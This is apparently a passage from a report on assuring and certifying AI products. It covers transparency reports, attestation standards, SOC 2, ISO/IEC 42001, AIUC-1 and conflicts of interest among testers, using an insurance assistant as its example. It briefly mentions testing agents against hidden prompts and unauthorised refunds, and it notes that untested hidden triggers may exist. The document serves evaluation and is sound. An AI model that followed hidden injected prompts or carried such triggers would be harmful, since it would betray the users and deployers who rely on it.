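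Company-wide reports are broader still, covering policies, review boards and staff training across all of a company's products. Microsoft has published one on responsible AI every year since 2024, and Google began a similar series in 2019. A client can learn from these reports who is in charge of AI risk at the company, but not how often any one product is wrong.

### What the law requires

Developers published all of this voluntarily at first. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to document new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to document older models.

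Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office can ask for technical documentation, including test methods and results. Companies that build products on a model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The public is entitled to only a summary of the training data. A vendor that sells in Europe can therefore ask the developer for documents that its clients will never see. The exception is open-source models, where most of these duties apply only to the most powerful ones.

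California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only a few companies do. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, so the largest companies' system cards are now partly legal documents. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

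The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without publishing anything about how often its model makes ordinary errors, such as misreading an insurance policy.

A second California law, which took effect the same day, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It also covers companies that substantially modify a system, so a vendor that retrains a rented model may have to publish its own summary.

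### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the largest developers on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and its distribution, use and effects.

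In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The average was 58 the year before, but the researchers had since revised the indicators, so a harder test may explain some of the fall.

The index measures only how much developers disclose. A developer earns the point for publishing a test result whether it is good or bad, so IBM's 95 does not mean that its models make fewer mistakes than OpenAI's. For the insurer, a low score mainly predicts that the vendor will have trouble answering questions about the model it rents.

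### What a vendor can take from the developer's report

A vendor cannot repeat everything the developer did, and doesn't need to, because some facts about a model stay true when it becomes part of a product. Other facts, such as how often the model gives unsafe answers, depend on the product's instructions, documents and filters.

| In the developer's report | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|
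| Version, release date, licence, forbidden uses | Rely on it, after checking that it rents the same version |
| Training data and its cut-off date | Rely on it and name the developer as the source, since the vendor cannot check |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | Usually rely on them, unless the product removes safeguards or adds powerful tools |
| Known weaknesses | Assume the product shares them until tests show otherwise |
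| Accuracy and invented facts | Test again, with the client's questions and documents |
| Refusals and bias | Test again, because instructions and filters change both |
| Resistance to hostile prompts | Test again, including prompts hidden in documents |

It is safer to assume that a product shares its model's reported weaknesses than that it shares the model's reported strengths. A developer's report that its model often guesses when it should say it doesn't know gives the vendor good reason to test for guessing. The vendor should still test if the model is reported to guess rarely, because the product's search component can introduce a new cause of guessing by returning only half of the relevant clause.

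The vendor should also keep the developer's statements separate from its own. "The developer reports that it trained the model on data up to January 2026" is accurate even if the developer made a mistake. If the vendor leaves out "The developer reports that", it is vouching for a claim it cannot check.

### The parts of an attestation engagement

An attestation engagement also starts with a company's statement about itself, but an independent practitioner then examines that statement. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for these engagements, except those on past financial figures. The definitions in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the standard, apply to the test of the insurance assistant as follows.

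| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the thing under examination | The vendor |
| Measurer or evaluator | Whoever measures it against the criteria | The vendor, with the insurer's claims handlers marking the answers |
| Practitioner | Whoever gathers evidence and gives the conclusion | An outside accounting firm |
| Intended users | Those the practitioner expects to use the report | The insurer's risk and procurement teams |
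| Underlying subject matter | The thing itself | Release 4.2's answers to policyholders |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for measuring it | The rules for sampling and marking, and the severity scale |
| Subject matter information | The result of the measurement | "24 of 1,200 answers (2.0%) contained a material error" |

The last row is distinct from the underlying subject matter. In an attestation, the practitioner concludes whether the 2.0% fairly states what the test found, not whether the assistant is good. If the accounting firm asked the 1,200 questions and marked the answers itself, that would be a direct engagement under the standard.

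Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to check some preconditions. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1* (2018), a South African guide for practitioners written for sustainability reports, concentrates on three: a rational purpose, an appropriate subject matter and suitable criteria. If the vendor wanted an opinion covering only questions about office hours, and planned to show it to insurers as proof of accuracy, a careful practitioner would doubt that the engagement had a rational purpose.

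Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five qualities. Each would rule out some ways of measuring the assistant:

- Relevance would rule out counting thumbs-up clicks, since a policyholder can like a wrong answer.
- Completeness would rule out a marking scheme that ignores missing conditions.
- Reliability would rule out a scale so vague that two experts often give different grades.
- Neutrality would rule out a scale on which the vendor had moved false promises of cover from "serious" to "moderate".
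- Understandability would rule out a composite score that the insurer's risk team could not interpret.

The users must also be able to see the criteria. CPA Academy, which trains American accountants, says a practitioner should confirm this under the US rules.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. If an automated judge misses a third of the errors, ten thousand of its marks are plentiful but poor evidence, and another ten thousand would not improve the quality. ISAE 3000 allows the practitioner to use an outside expert. An accounting firm would need one here, because few accountants can tell whether a motor policy covers a hire car.

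The last element is a written conclusion. If the practitioner cannot get enough evidence, and a qualified conclusion would not be adequate, the practitioner must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw where the law allows. A company that publishes its own system card has no such duty and can leave out a test that didn't work.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they must reduce the risk of wrongly approving a materially misstated figure to "an acceptably low level", and they give a positive opinion. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only whether anything they found made them believe the figure was materially misstated. Limited assurance must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

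The US standards have the same two levels under other names, plus a service that gives no assurance at all.

| Level | US name | What the practitioner writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | "In our opinion, the statement is fairly stated, in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Review | "We are not aware of any material changes that the statement needs." |
| No assurance | Agreed-upon procedures | "We performed these steps and found the following." |

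A review and an examination can involve very different amounts of checking. The claims handlers passed 1,176 of the assistant's 1,200 answers. Suppose they missed six material errors, so that the true count was 30 rather than 24, and that the insurer would care about the difference between a 2.5% error rate and a 2% one. If the practitioner's expert re-marked 200 of the passed answers at random, there would be a 33% chance that the sample would include none of the six. Re-marking 460 would reduce that chance to 5% but take about 23 hours instead of 10. Neither set of standards fixes a percentage, so the practitioner has to judge how much checking is enough. They might accept the smaller sample for a review but would want something closer to the larger one for an examination.

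Many third-party AI tests resemble agreed-upon procedures, because the testing firm reports scores without concluding that the tests were sufficient. ISAE 3000 expressly excludes agreed-upon procedures from assurance. These tests can still meet an insurer's needs if the insurer's staff know how to interpret the scores.

The US attestation rules have three parts, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). One section applies to every engagement, a second set of sections depends on the level of service, and a third adds requirements for particular subjects. Those subjects include financial forecasts, legal compliance and a service company's controls over financial reporting, but not AI, so an accountant who examined the assistant's error rate would use only the first two parts.

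The Auditing Standards Board, which writes these rules, proposed a large revision in February and March 2026. The revision would add one new subject, sustainability, and would not apply until June 2029. So accountants will probably have to work out the details of AI engagements themselves for some years.

According to CPA Academy, the usual US examination requires a written assertion from the responsible party, and without one the practitioner has to conduct a direct examination and measure the subject matter independently. In the usual examination, the practitioner may give an opinion on either the subject matter or the assertion, as *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* sets out. The first document a vendor needs to write is therefore a dated, signed statement of what it claims.

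### A date or a period

That statement has to specify the time it covers. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older American standard, called for an assertion to identify "the point in time or period of time covered". The test of the assistant took a few days, so it supports a statement about those days.

Suppose the vendor wanted to claim a 2.0% error rate for a whole quarter. The assistant might make errors on 2% of questions for ten weeks and then, after a bad update, on 6% for three. Its average for the quarter would be 2.9%, but a test in the fifth week would have found about 2%. To support a claim about the quarter, the vendor would have to sample questions from every week. With 1,200 questions spread evenly, about 277 would come from the three bad weeks, with around 17 errors among them, enough to notice in the weekly figures.

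An average over a period can also mix results from different releases and so describe none of them. If the vendor replaced release 4.2 with 4.3 halfway through the quarter, the insurer, which will be using 4.3, would learn more from a test of that release alone.

### A transparency report as an assertion

A developer's report can be the starting point for an attestation. In PwC's proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, management would assert that an AI system complied with a standard, and a third party would give assurance on that assertion. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) cites this proposal and distinguishes between checking whether a system performs as its maker claims and judging it against outside criteria.

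Checking a company's own claims is simpler than checking its product against outside criteria, because the answer is often yes or no and the law already punishes false advertising. But the company decides what to claim. A vendor could truthfully assert that its assistant answers within three seconds and get a clean opinion, and an insurer would still know nothing about wrong answers. Outside criteria prevent this, but they have to be written first.

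A transparency report is at most the company's assertion. Much of a typical system card falls short of an assertion, because a sentence such as "we carefully evaluated the model for bias" contains nothing for a practitioner to measure. A table of test scores comes closer, but usually lacks several things a practitioner would need.

Agreed criteria are the hardest part of an attestation to supply. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that no comprehensive framework exists for examining AI systems. General guides to AI risk management exist, but auditors have to supplement them, since an error that hardly matters in a holiday-booking tool could be fatal in one that helps with heart surgery. Two developers can also define "hallucination rate" differently and each report theirs accurately.

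The scope is often not fixed either, since developers choose which tests to include in each card and can drop one from the next. In an attestation, the parties agree on the scope before the work starts. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls this "scope negotiation" and says it begins with the risks the vendor is trying to control. The insurer should ask to see the agreed scope, because a vendor negotiating alone might leave out the flood questions.

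Outsiders also can't inspect the evidence, because a card gives scores but seldom the questions, replies or marks behind them. An attestation opinion doesn't disclose these either, but the practitioner has seen them under a confidentiality agreement and has to keep a record of what they examined.

Finally, transparency reports are not independent, because developers write them about their own products. A developer may be scrupulous, as Anthropic was when it corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, but readers have no way to tell a scrupulous developer from one that left out bad results.

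### What an accountant could sign

Suppose the vendor asserts in writing that the assistant gave materially wrong answers to 2.0% of 1,200 questions. An accounting firm could give an opinion on that after checking four things. It would repeat the random draw from the insurer's own logs, to make sure that no awkward questions had disappeared. It would compare the tested configuration with the one on sale. Its insurance expert would re-mark a sample of the answers, and its staff would redo the arithmetic. The opinion might read:

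> We have examined the vendor's statement that release 4.2 made a material error on 24 of 1,200 questions (2.0%) between 9 and 13 November 2026. The vendor drew the questions at random from the October log and applied the attached marking rules. In our opinion, the statement is fairly stated, in all material respects.

If the re-marking turned up more errors, the vendor could correct the figure and get a clean opinion on the new one. If the vendor refused, the firm would have to report the misstatement. A clean opinion therefore doesn't mean the product did well. An assistant that got 30% of its answers wrong could get one if the vendor's statement gave that error rate.

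The firm could also confirm that the vendor used the stated formula correctly to calculate the interval of 1.35% to 2.96%. It should ask for a larger sample before signing the vendor's other claim, that fewer than 1% of answers about cover contain a serious error. That claim passed only narrowly, and it could fail if some questions tend to fail together.

No accountant could attest that an assistant is "safe". ISAE 3000 defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reports and the proper measurement under the criteria. "Safe" comes with no criteria, so an accountant could not find a misstatement even in principle. The claim also covers failures that no test can rule out, such as a hidden trigger that nobody has tried.

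The vendor might try to solve this by defining "safe" as "no critical errors in 1,200 answers". The statement could then be true, but readers would take "safe" to mean much more, so the practitioner should object to the word. The practitioner could instead sign the statement "Release 4.2 made no critical errors in 1,200 answers", which makes the same claim without the misleading word.

Opinions of this kind still seem to be uncommon. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (July 2025) quotes the organisation's AI specialist, Melissa Robertson, as saying that many accounting firms were "still exploring" AI assurance as a service. The terminology is also unsettled. Supkis Cheek prefers "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places and a firm can break the rules by misusing it.

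### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 is the signed report that a software vendor is most likely to have. Licensed accountants produce it under US attestation standards, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). They examine a company's controls, the procedures it uses to keep its systems secure and working. Security is always in scope, according to the consultancy Tevora, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

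Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains that a SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether the company has designed suitable controls, and a Type 2 report covers whether those controls worked over a period. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, because a vendor could get a Type 1 report on an excellent rule about deleting customer data and stop following the rule within days.

A SOC 2 report is good evidence on several of the insurer's questions that nobody can answer by testing the assistant. It can cover controls over access, retention and deletion, as the advisory firm Baker Tilly notes. But it does not measure the quality of the assistant's answers. Even for "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, the auditor would normally look at controls. For example, the vendor might require its test suite to run before every release and a manager to approve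 the results. The auditor could check the records for a sample of releases and find that this always happened, even if the suite contained only ten easy questions.

The insurer should also read the system description near the front of the report. The vendor may have obtained the report for an older product, so it may not cover the assistant. The report may also exclude the model developer's controls, because the standards let a company carve out its suppliers.

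The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would merge overlapping criteria and add AI-related "points of focus" (matters for companies and auditors to consider under each criterion). The new points include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data), training data management, and disclosing that an output came from AI. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier.

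Until then, auditors will use the 2017 criteria, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The accounting firm KPMG expects three areas to need attention wherever AI is involved: management's description of its system, risk assessment, and the audit team's skills.

A second proposal, in November, concerns the criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA has also partnered with an AI insurance business on a combined certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

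The October draft would make a SOC 2 report more useful to the insurer, because an auditor who considers model monitoring may discover that the vendor does none. The report still would not measure the model's errors. A vendor could monitor its model diligently, record a 2% error rate every month and satisfy the criteria.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to build a form of assurance that covers both a company's procedures and the resulting system. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a process for outside experts:

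1. The assurance team identifies the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and the people it affects.
2. It interviews them about every stage from the original business purpose to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documentation.
3. It grades each topic on a four-point scale (lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading), once for the process and once for the outcome.
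4. It writes a report with an overall rating and recommendations.

The report template, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, borrows from accounting. It has a statement of scope with the date, the interviewees and the material reviewed. It separates the organisation's responsibilities from the assurance team's, requires the team to be independent, and gives an opinion with its basis. The opinion is one of four ratings:

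| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team did not get enough access to evaluate the system |
| 2 | The system falls short of baseline expectations |
| 3 | It meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice |
| 4 | It meets best practice and the state of the art |

The lowest rating is much like an accountant's refusal to give a conclusion, and few AI evaluations have an equivalent. An organisation that withholds its code and data receives a "1" on the front page, instead of a favourable report that mentions the omission in a footnote.

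The framework departs from accounting practice in other respects. Kim and colleagues contrast audits, which they describe as punitive and focused on outcomes, with assurance, which they see as constructive and continuous. In ISAE 3000, however, an audit is a kind of assurance engagement, and consulting is not assurance. The difference matters for independence, because a team that recommends improvements and returns a year later to assess them is partly assessing its own advice.

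The template also doesn't state whether the opinion gives reasonable or limited assurance. Its criteria are public and detailed, a real improvement on most system cards. But the researchers derived them from earlier literature and their own experience, and no industry has agreed on them yet.

The researchers tested the framework on two real systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private company and had already been retired; they interviewed four of the company's employees. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. For this system they interviewed seven people, including three users but nobody in need of housing, although the framework lists affected communities among the people to consult. They then gave a ten-minute presentation to six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance, found through their own professional networks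 and referrals, and asked for their opinions.

The researchers conclude that the framework is usable and can find problems specific to a system, but they call the evidence exploratory. They had designed the grading scale partly from the interviews on the first system, so its success on that system is weak evidence. They also applied the framework themselves, and the six specialists judged it without using it. They say it would take a randomised study over several years to find out whether the framework improves AI systems.

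An insurer would also have difficulty with two of the five rated stages, data collection and statistical modelling, because the assistant's vendor mostly left them to the model's developer. The vendor could show its own documents, instructions and tests, but not the model's training data or code. An assurance team that applied the template strictly might have to give those stages the lowest rating, however carefully the vendor had built its own part of the product.

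## Certificates for AI products and the independence of testers

A vendor without an accountant's opinion may have a certificate, which records a certifying body's decision that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The insurer's procurement team might find two or three certification badges on the vendor's website, and each could cover something different, such as how the vendor manages AI or how one product behaved under attack. The team also needs to know who made each decision and who paid for it.

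### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A certified company must assess how its AI could harm people, set objectives, check whether it meets them, and correct what goes wrong.

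The certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. That audit takes two to five days or more, about a third as long as the original audit, and consists of document reviews and meetings with the people responsible.

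As with a SOC 2 report, the auditor can confirm that the vendor tests every release without asking the assistant a question. The standard also sets no maximum error rate, because each company chooses its own objectives. If the vendor aims for fewer than 5% wrong answers and measures 4%, it has met its objective, even though the insurer wants less than 1%.

The certificate still has some value to the insurer. A vendor with a working management system is less likely to release version 4.3 without testing it, or to lose the record of a complaint about flood cover.

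### AIUC-1, from scoping to retest

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does involve testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American start-up, launched it in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent a *Response to Consultation* that reproduces the standard's 15 July release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so details may have changed since.

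That release has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most concern safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can reach or a plan for what to do after a harmful answer. Only six require third-party tests, which cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's subject, risks that the customer defines, hallucinations, and unsafe tool calls (actions the agent takes through other software).

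**Scoping.** The vendor and AIUC first decide which product to assess. A company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. If the assistant's vendor serves ten insurers, each with its own documents and settings, it could have one insurer's version certified and show the badge to the other nine.

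AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and work with the vendor to close them. An outside auditor then examines the policies, system settings and records. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, describes BSI's role as auditing operational controls.

**Testing.** AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Suppose the assistant could also refund premiums. In AIUC's example for refunds, the auditor checks that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that the system records each one. The tester then tries to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because a limit in the settings may not work in practice, and a tester may miss a weakness that is obvious from the settings.

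Vendors can repair weaknesses during this stage, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. The repairs help customers, but the final results may then describe a product that its maker has adjusted to pass those tests. Testing the repaired product with new attacks would provide better evidence than repeating the old ones.

According to the American audit firm Sensiba, the auditor writes the final report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The vendor receives the certificate, the report with its test results, and a badge for its website. The process usually takes four to ten weeks.

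The certificate is valid for twelve months, as long as the product undergoes technical testing at least every three months. This is much more frequent than the yearly ISO audit, but it still leaves long gaps for a heavily used product. If the insurer's assistant received a bad update the day after a retest, it could answer about 120,000 questions before the next one.

Even the tests may not give the insurer an error rate it can use. Outside experts must evaluate hallucinations every three months, but the requirement sets no maximum rate. Some useful safeguards, including flagging high-risk answers for human review, are optional. The two requirements on society, which concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, allow a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails, so it may be able to meet them with documentation alone.

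### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. According to Bramwell, the partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The service is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A vendor that advertises the combined certification in December 2026 is therefore either in the pilot or advertising it prematurely.

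The pairing makes sense because AIUC's tests cover how the assistant answers, and a SOC 2 report covers little of that. The accountants must also follow their profession's independence rules and undergo reviews by other firms. But those rules apply to the accountants' part of the work, and AIUC still runs the tests and issues its own certificate.

### One company, several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. According to Zeltser, the security specialist Zack Korman has argued that these roles create conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns money when more vendors get certified, so it has a reason to write requirements that vendors can meet and run tests that they can pass.

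AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If they certify a dangerous agent and it causes losses, their own business will suffer. A rating agency or an ordinary auditor risks only lawsuits and damage to its reputation when its customers fail.

The reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient test misses a flaw that adds $100,000 a year to expected claims, and that a strict test would have cost AIUC a customer worth $40,000. If AIUC bore all the losses, it would lose more from leniency than it gained. If it bore a tenth of them, it would lose $10,000 and keep $40,000. A client therefore needs to know which company pays the claims and whether that company checks AIUC's tests independently.

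Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim. If the assistant wrongly tells a policyholder that her policy does not cover a hire car, she may pay for one herself. Thousands of such errors could cost policyholders a lot of money without AIUC having to pay anything.

In some older schemes, insurers' money does seem to make testers stricter. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and usually buys them from dealers. Carmakers don't pay for the tests or choose which car to send. In AIUC's scheme, the vendor is the customer and helps set the scope.

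One advantage of AIUC's central role is that vendors can't shop around for a more lenient tester, because AIUC runs all the technical tests. They can still choose among the auditors who examine their controls. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, every certified agent could have the same weakness. AIUC also disclosed its commercial interest and said that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use of AI is properly set up and controlled.

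### When the company under test pays

Most testers and certifiers have a simpler version of the same conflict, because the company they examine pays them. The best-known evidence of its effect comes from credit ratings. In the early 1970s, companies that issued bonds paid Moody's for its ratings, while investors still paid Standard & Poor's (S&P). In 1974 S&P also began charging the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The increase came in bonds where the conflict was greatest, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the issuer was a weaker borrower.

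The comparison of Moody's and S&P is stronger evidence than the 2008 financial crisis, which people cite more often, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by issuers probably contributed, but so did poor models and a collapse in house prices that few people had expected.

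A certificate can mislead a client even if every auditor is honest, because auditors make mistakes and a vendor may be able to hide an unfavourable result. Suppose a product ought to fail, and each of three auditors has an independent 20% chance of passing it. A vendor that tries all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³), and could then show the client only a favourable report.

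An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a different system. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

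The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an assistant's answers. But insurers could copy most of the design. Vendors would pay into a fund run by a trade association, which would assign a tester to each product and send a second tester to repeat some of the work. A single insurer can do this on a smaller scale by choosing and paying the tester itself and including the cost in the contract price.

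### New York City's hiring audits

An auditor's independence does not help much if the company can decide what the auditor examines or whether to have an audit at all. A 2021 New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor.

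The audit itself is narrow. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and keep using the tool, although it may risk a lawsuit under other laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover discrimination by age or disability, or whether the tool is good at picking workers.

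The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the employer makes the first judgement about whether it does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. It is unclear how many of the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition.

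Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

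An AI vendor could use the same freedom by hiring an independent firm to test only the easy questions. The firm would have no conflict of interest as the New York law defines it, but the insurer would learn nothing about flood cover from its report.

### Who checks the checkers

Accreditation is a formal decision that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of work. National accreditation bodies make this decision for ISO/IEC 42001. They include UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands, and the certifier BSI has accreditation from all three. The accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures, watches some of its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies also review one another under international agreements.

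ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds to a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from consulting on management systems they certify. AIUC's help with closing gaps might break such a rule, depending on whether its staff only point out the problems or also design the solutions.

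Accreditation for AI work is recent. ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. The first went to Schellman, an American assessment firm that was also AIUC's first auditor.

| | What the examiner looks at | Does anyone test the product's behaviour? | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Not as part of the certification | A national accreditation body |
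| SOC 2 | The company's controls | Not normally | The accounting profession and its licensing authorities |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behaviour of a named agent | Yes, at least every three months | AIUC |

A firm such as Schellman can be "accredited" in two different senses. Its ISO accreditation involves examination by a body that neither wrote the standard nor issues the certificates, while its AIUC-1 accreditation comes from the company that runs the scheme. Zeltser makes a similar point about calling AIUC-1 a "standard", a label that rests on AIUC's own authority.

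National accreditation does not remove every conflict of interest, since certifiers pay fees to the bodies that accredit them. But UKAS has little reason to attract certifiers by being lenient, because it is the only national accreditation body that the British government recognises. A bigger limitation for the insurer is that accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a firm can audit management systems, not that it can design a fair sample of insurance questions or tell a serious error from a minor one. Testing laboratories have a separate accreditation standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but accreditation works best when laboratories have an agreed method to follow, and testers of generative AI still disagree about many of their methods.

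### The British roadmap

The British government's roadmap of September 2025 considered three ways to improve the quality of third-party AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The lack of agreed methods helps explain why the government chose to start with the people. It planned to bring together a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills that assurance work requires.

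The consortium would also work out what information assurance firms need from the companies they examine, which could help outside testers more than a code of ethics. Even a highly qualified tester can't explain why the assistant promised a hire car for fourteen days if they can't see its search results. The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools and methods.

Starting with professional standards is reasonable when technical methods are changing so fast. But it gives clients little help for now, because an insurer cannot tell from a voluntary code whether a particular test was good, and a firm that dislikes the code can ignore it.

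### The White House accord

In the United States, some of the largest AI developers committed to outside assessment in an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026. The accord calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators check whether those controls work. Internal teams would address any risks found, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response.

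Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment, one with months of work by experts and the other with a brief review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent reviews of the assessors' work. An assessor also needs to be able to report unfavorable findings when the developer disputes them or tries to narrow the scope.

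Desai has an interest in strict requirements, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and such requirements could keep cheaper competitors out of the market. Desai also praises the joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, and Schellman is an AIUC-1 auditor. The objection is still a good one, because a board or regulator that receives two "independent assessments" under the accord has no common standard for comparing them. But New York City's experience suggests that defining independence is not enough, since its law included a definition and employers could still decide that their tools were out of scope.

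The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, starts from the purpose of assessment instead of the assessor's qualifications. It compares a wide range of proposals, including requiring independent audits of particular uses of AI and developing a range of "independent verification organisations" that certify models. Other proposals would set up a single independent or semi-independent testing body, have a government body approve AI systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies.

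The Center warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A useful assessment therefore has to meet at least three conditions, and each would affect a test of the insurance assistant:

- It has to examine the main causes of harm. The tester would need access to the assistant's document search, since an outdated policy document can produce a wrong answer even if the model is excellent.
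- It has to cover the harms that matter to the people affected. A test for offensive language is easy to buy, but policyholders have more to fear from a false promise of cover.
- It has to protect those people. If a certificate gave the vendor a defence against lawsuits, for example, a policyholder with a wrong answer could end up worse off because the product was certified.

AIUC-1 could meet the second condition through its test for customer-defined risks, provided the insurer helps define them. If the vendor defines them alone, the insurer may discover after signing the contract that nobody tested for false promises of cover.

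### AI Assurance Levels

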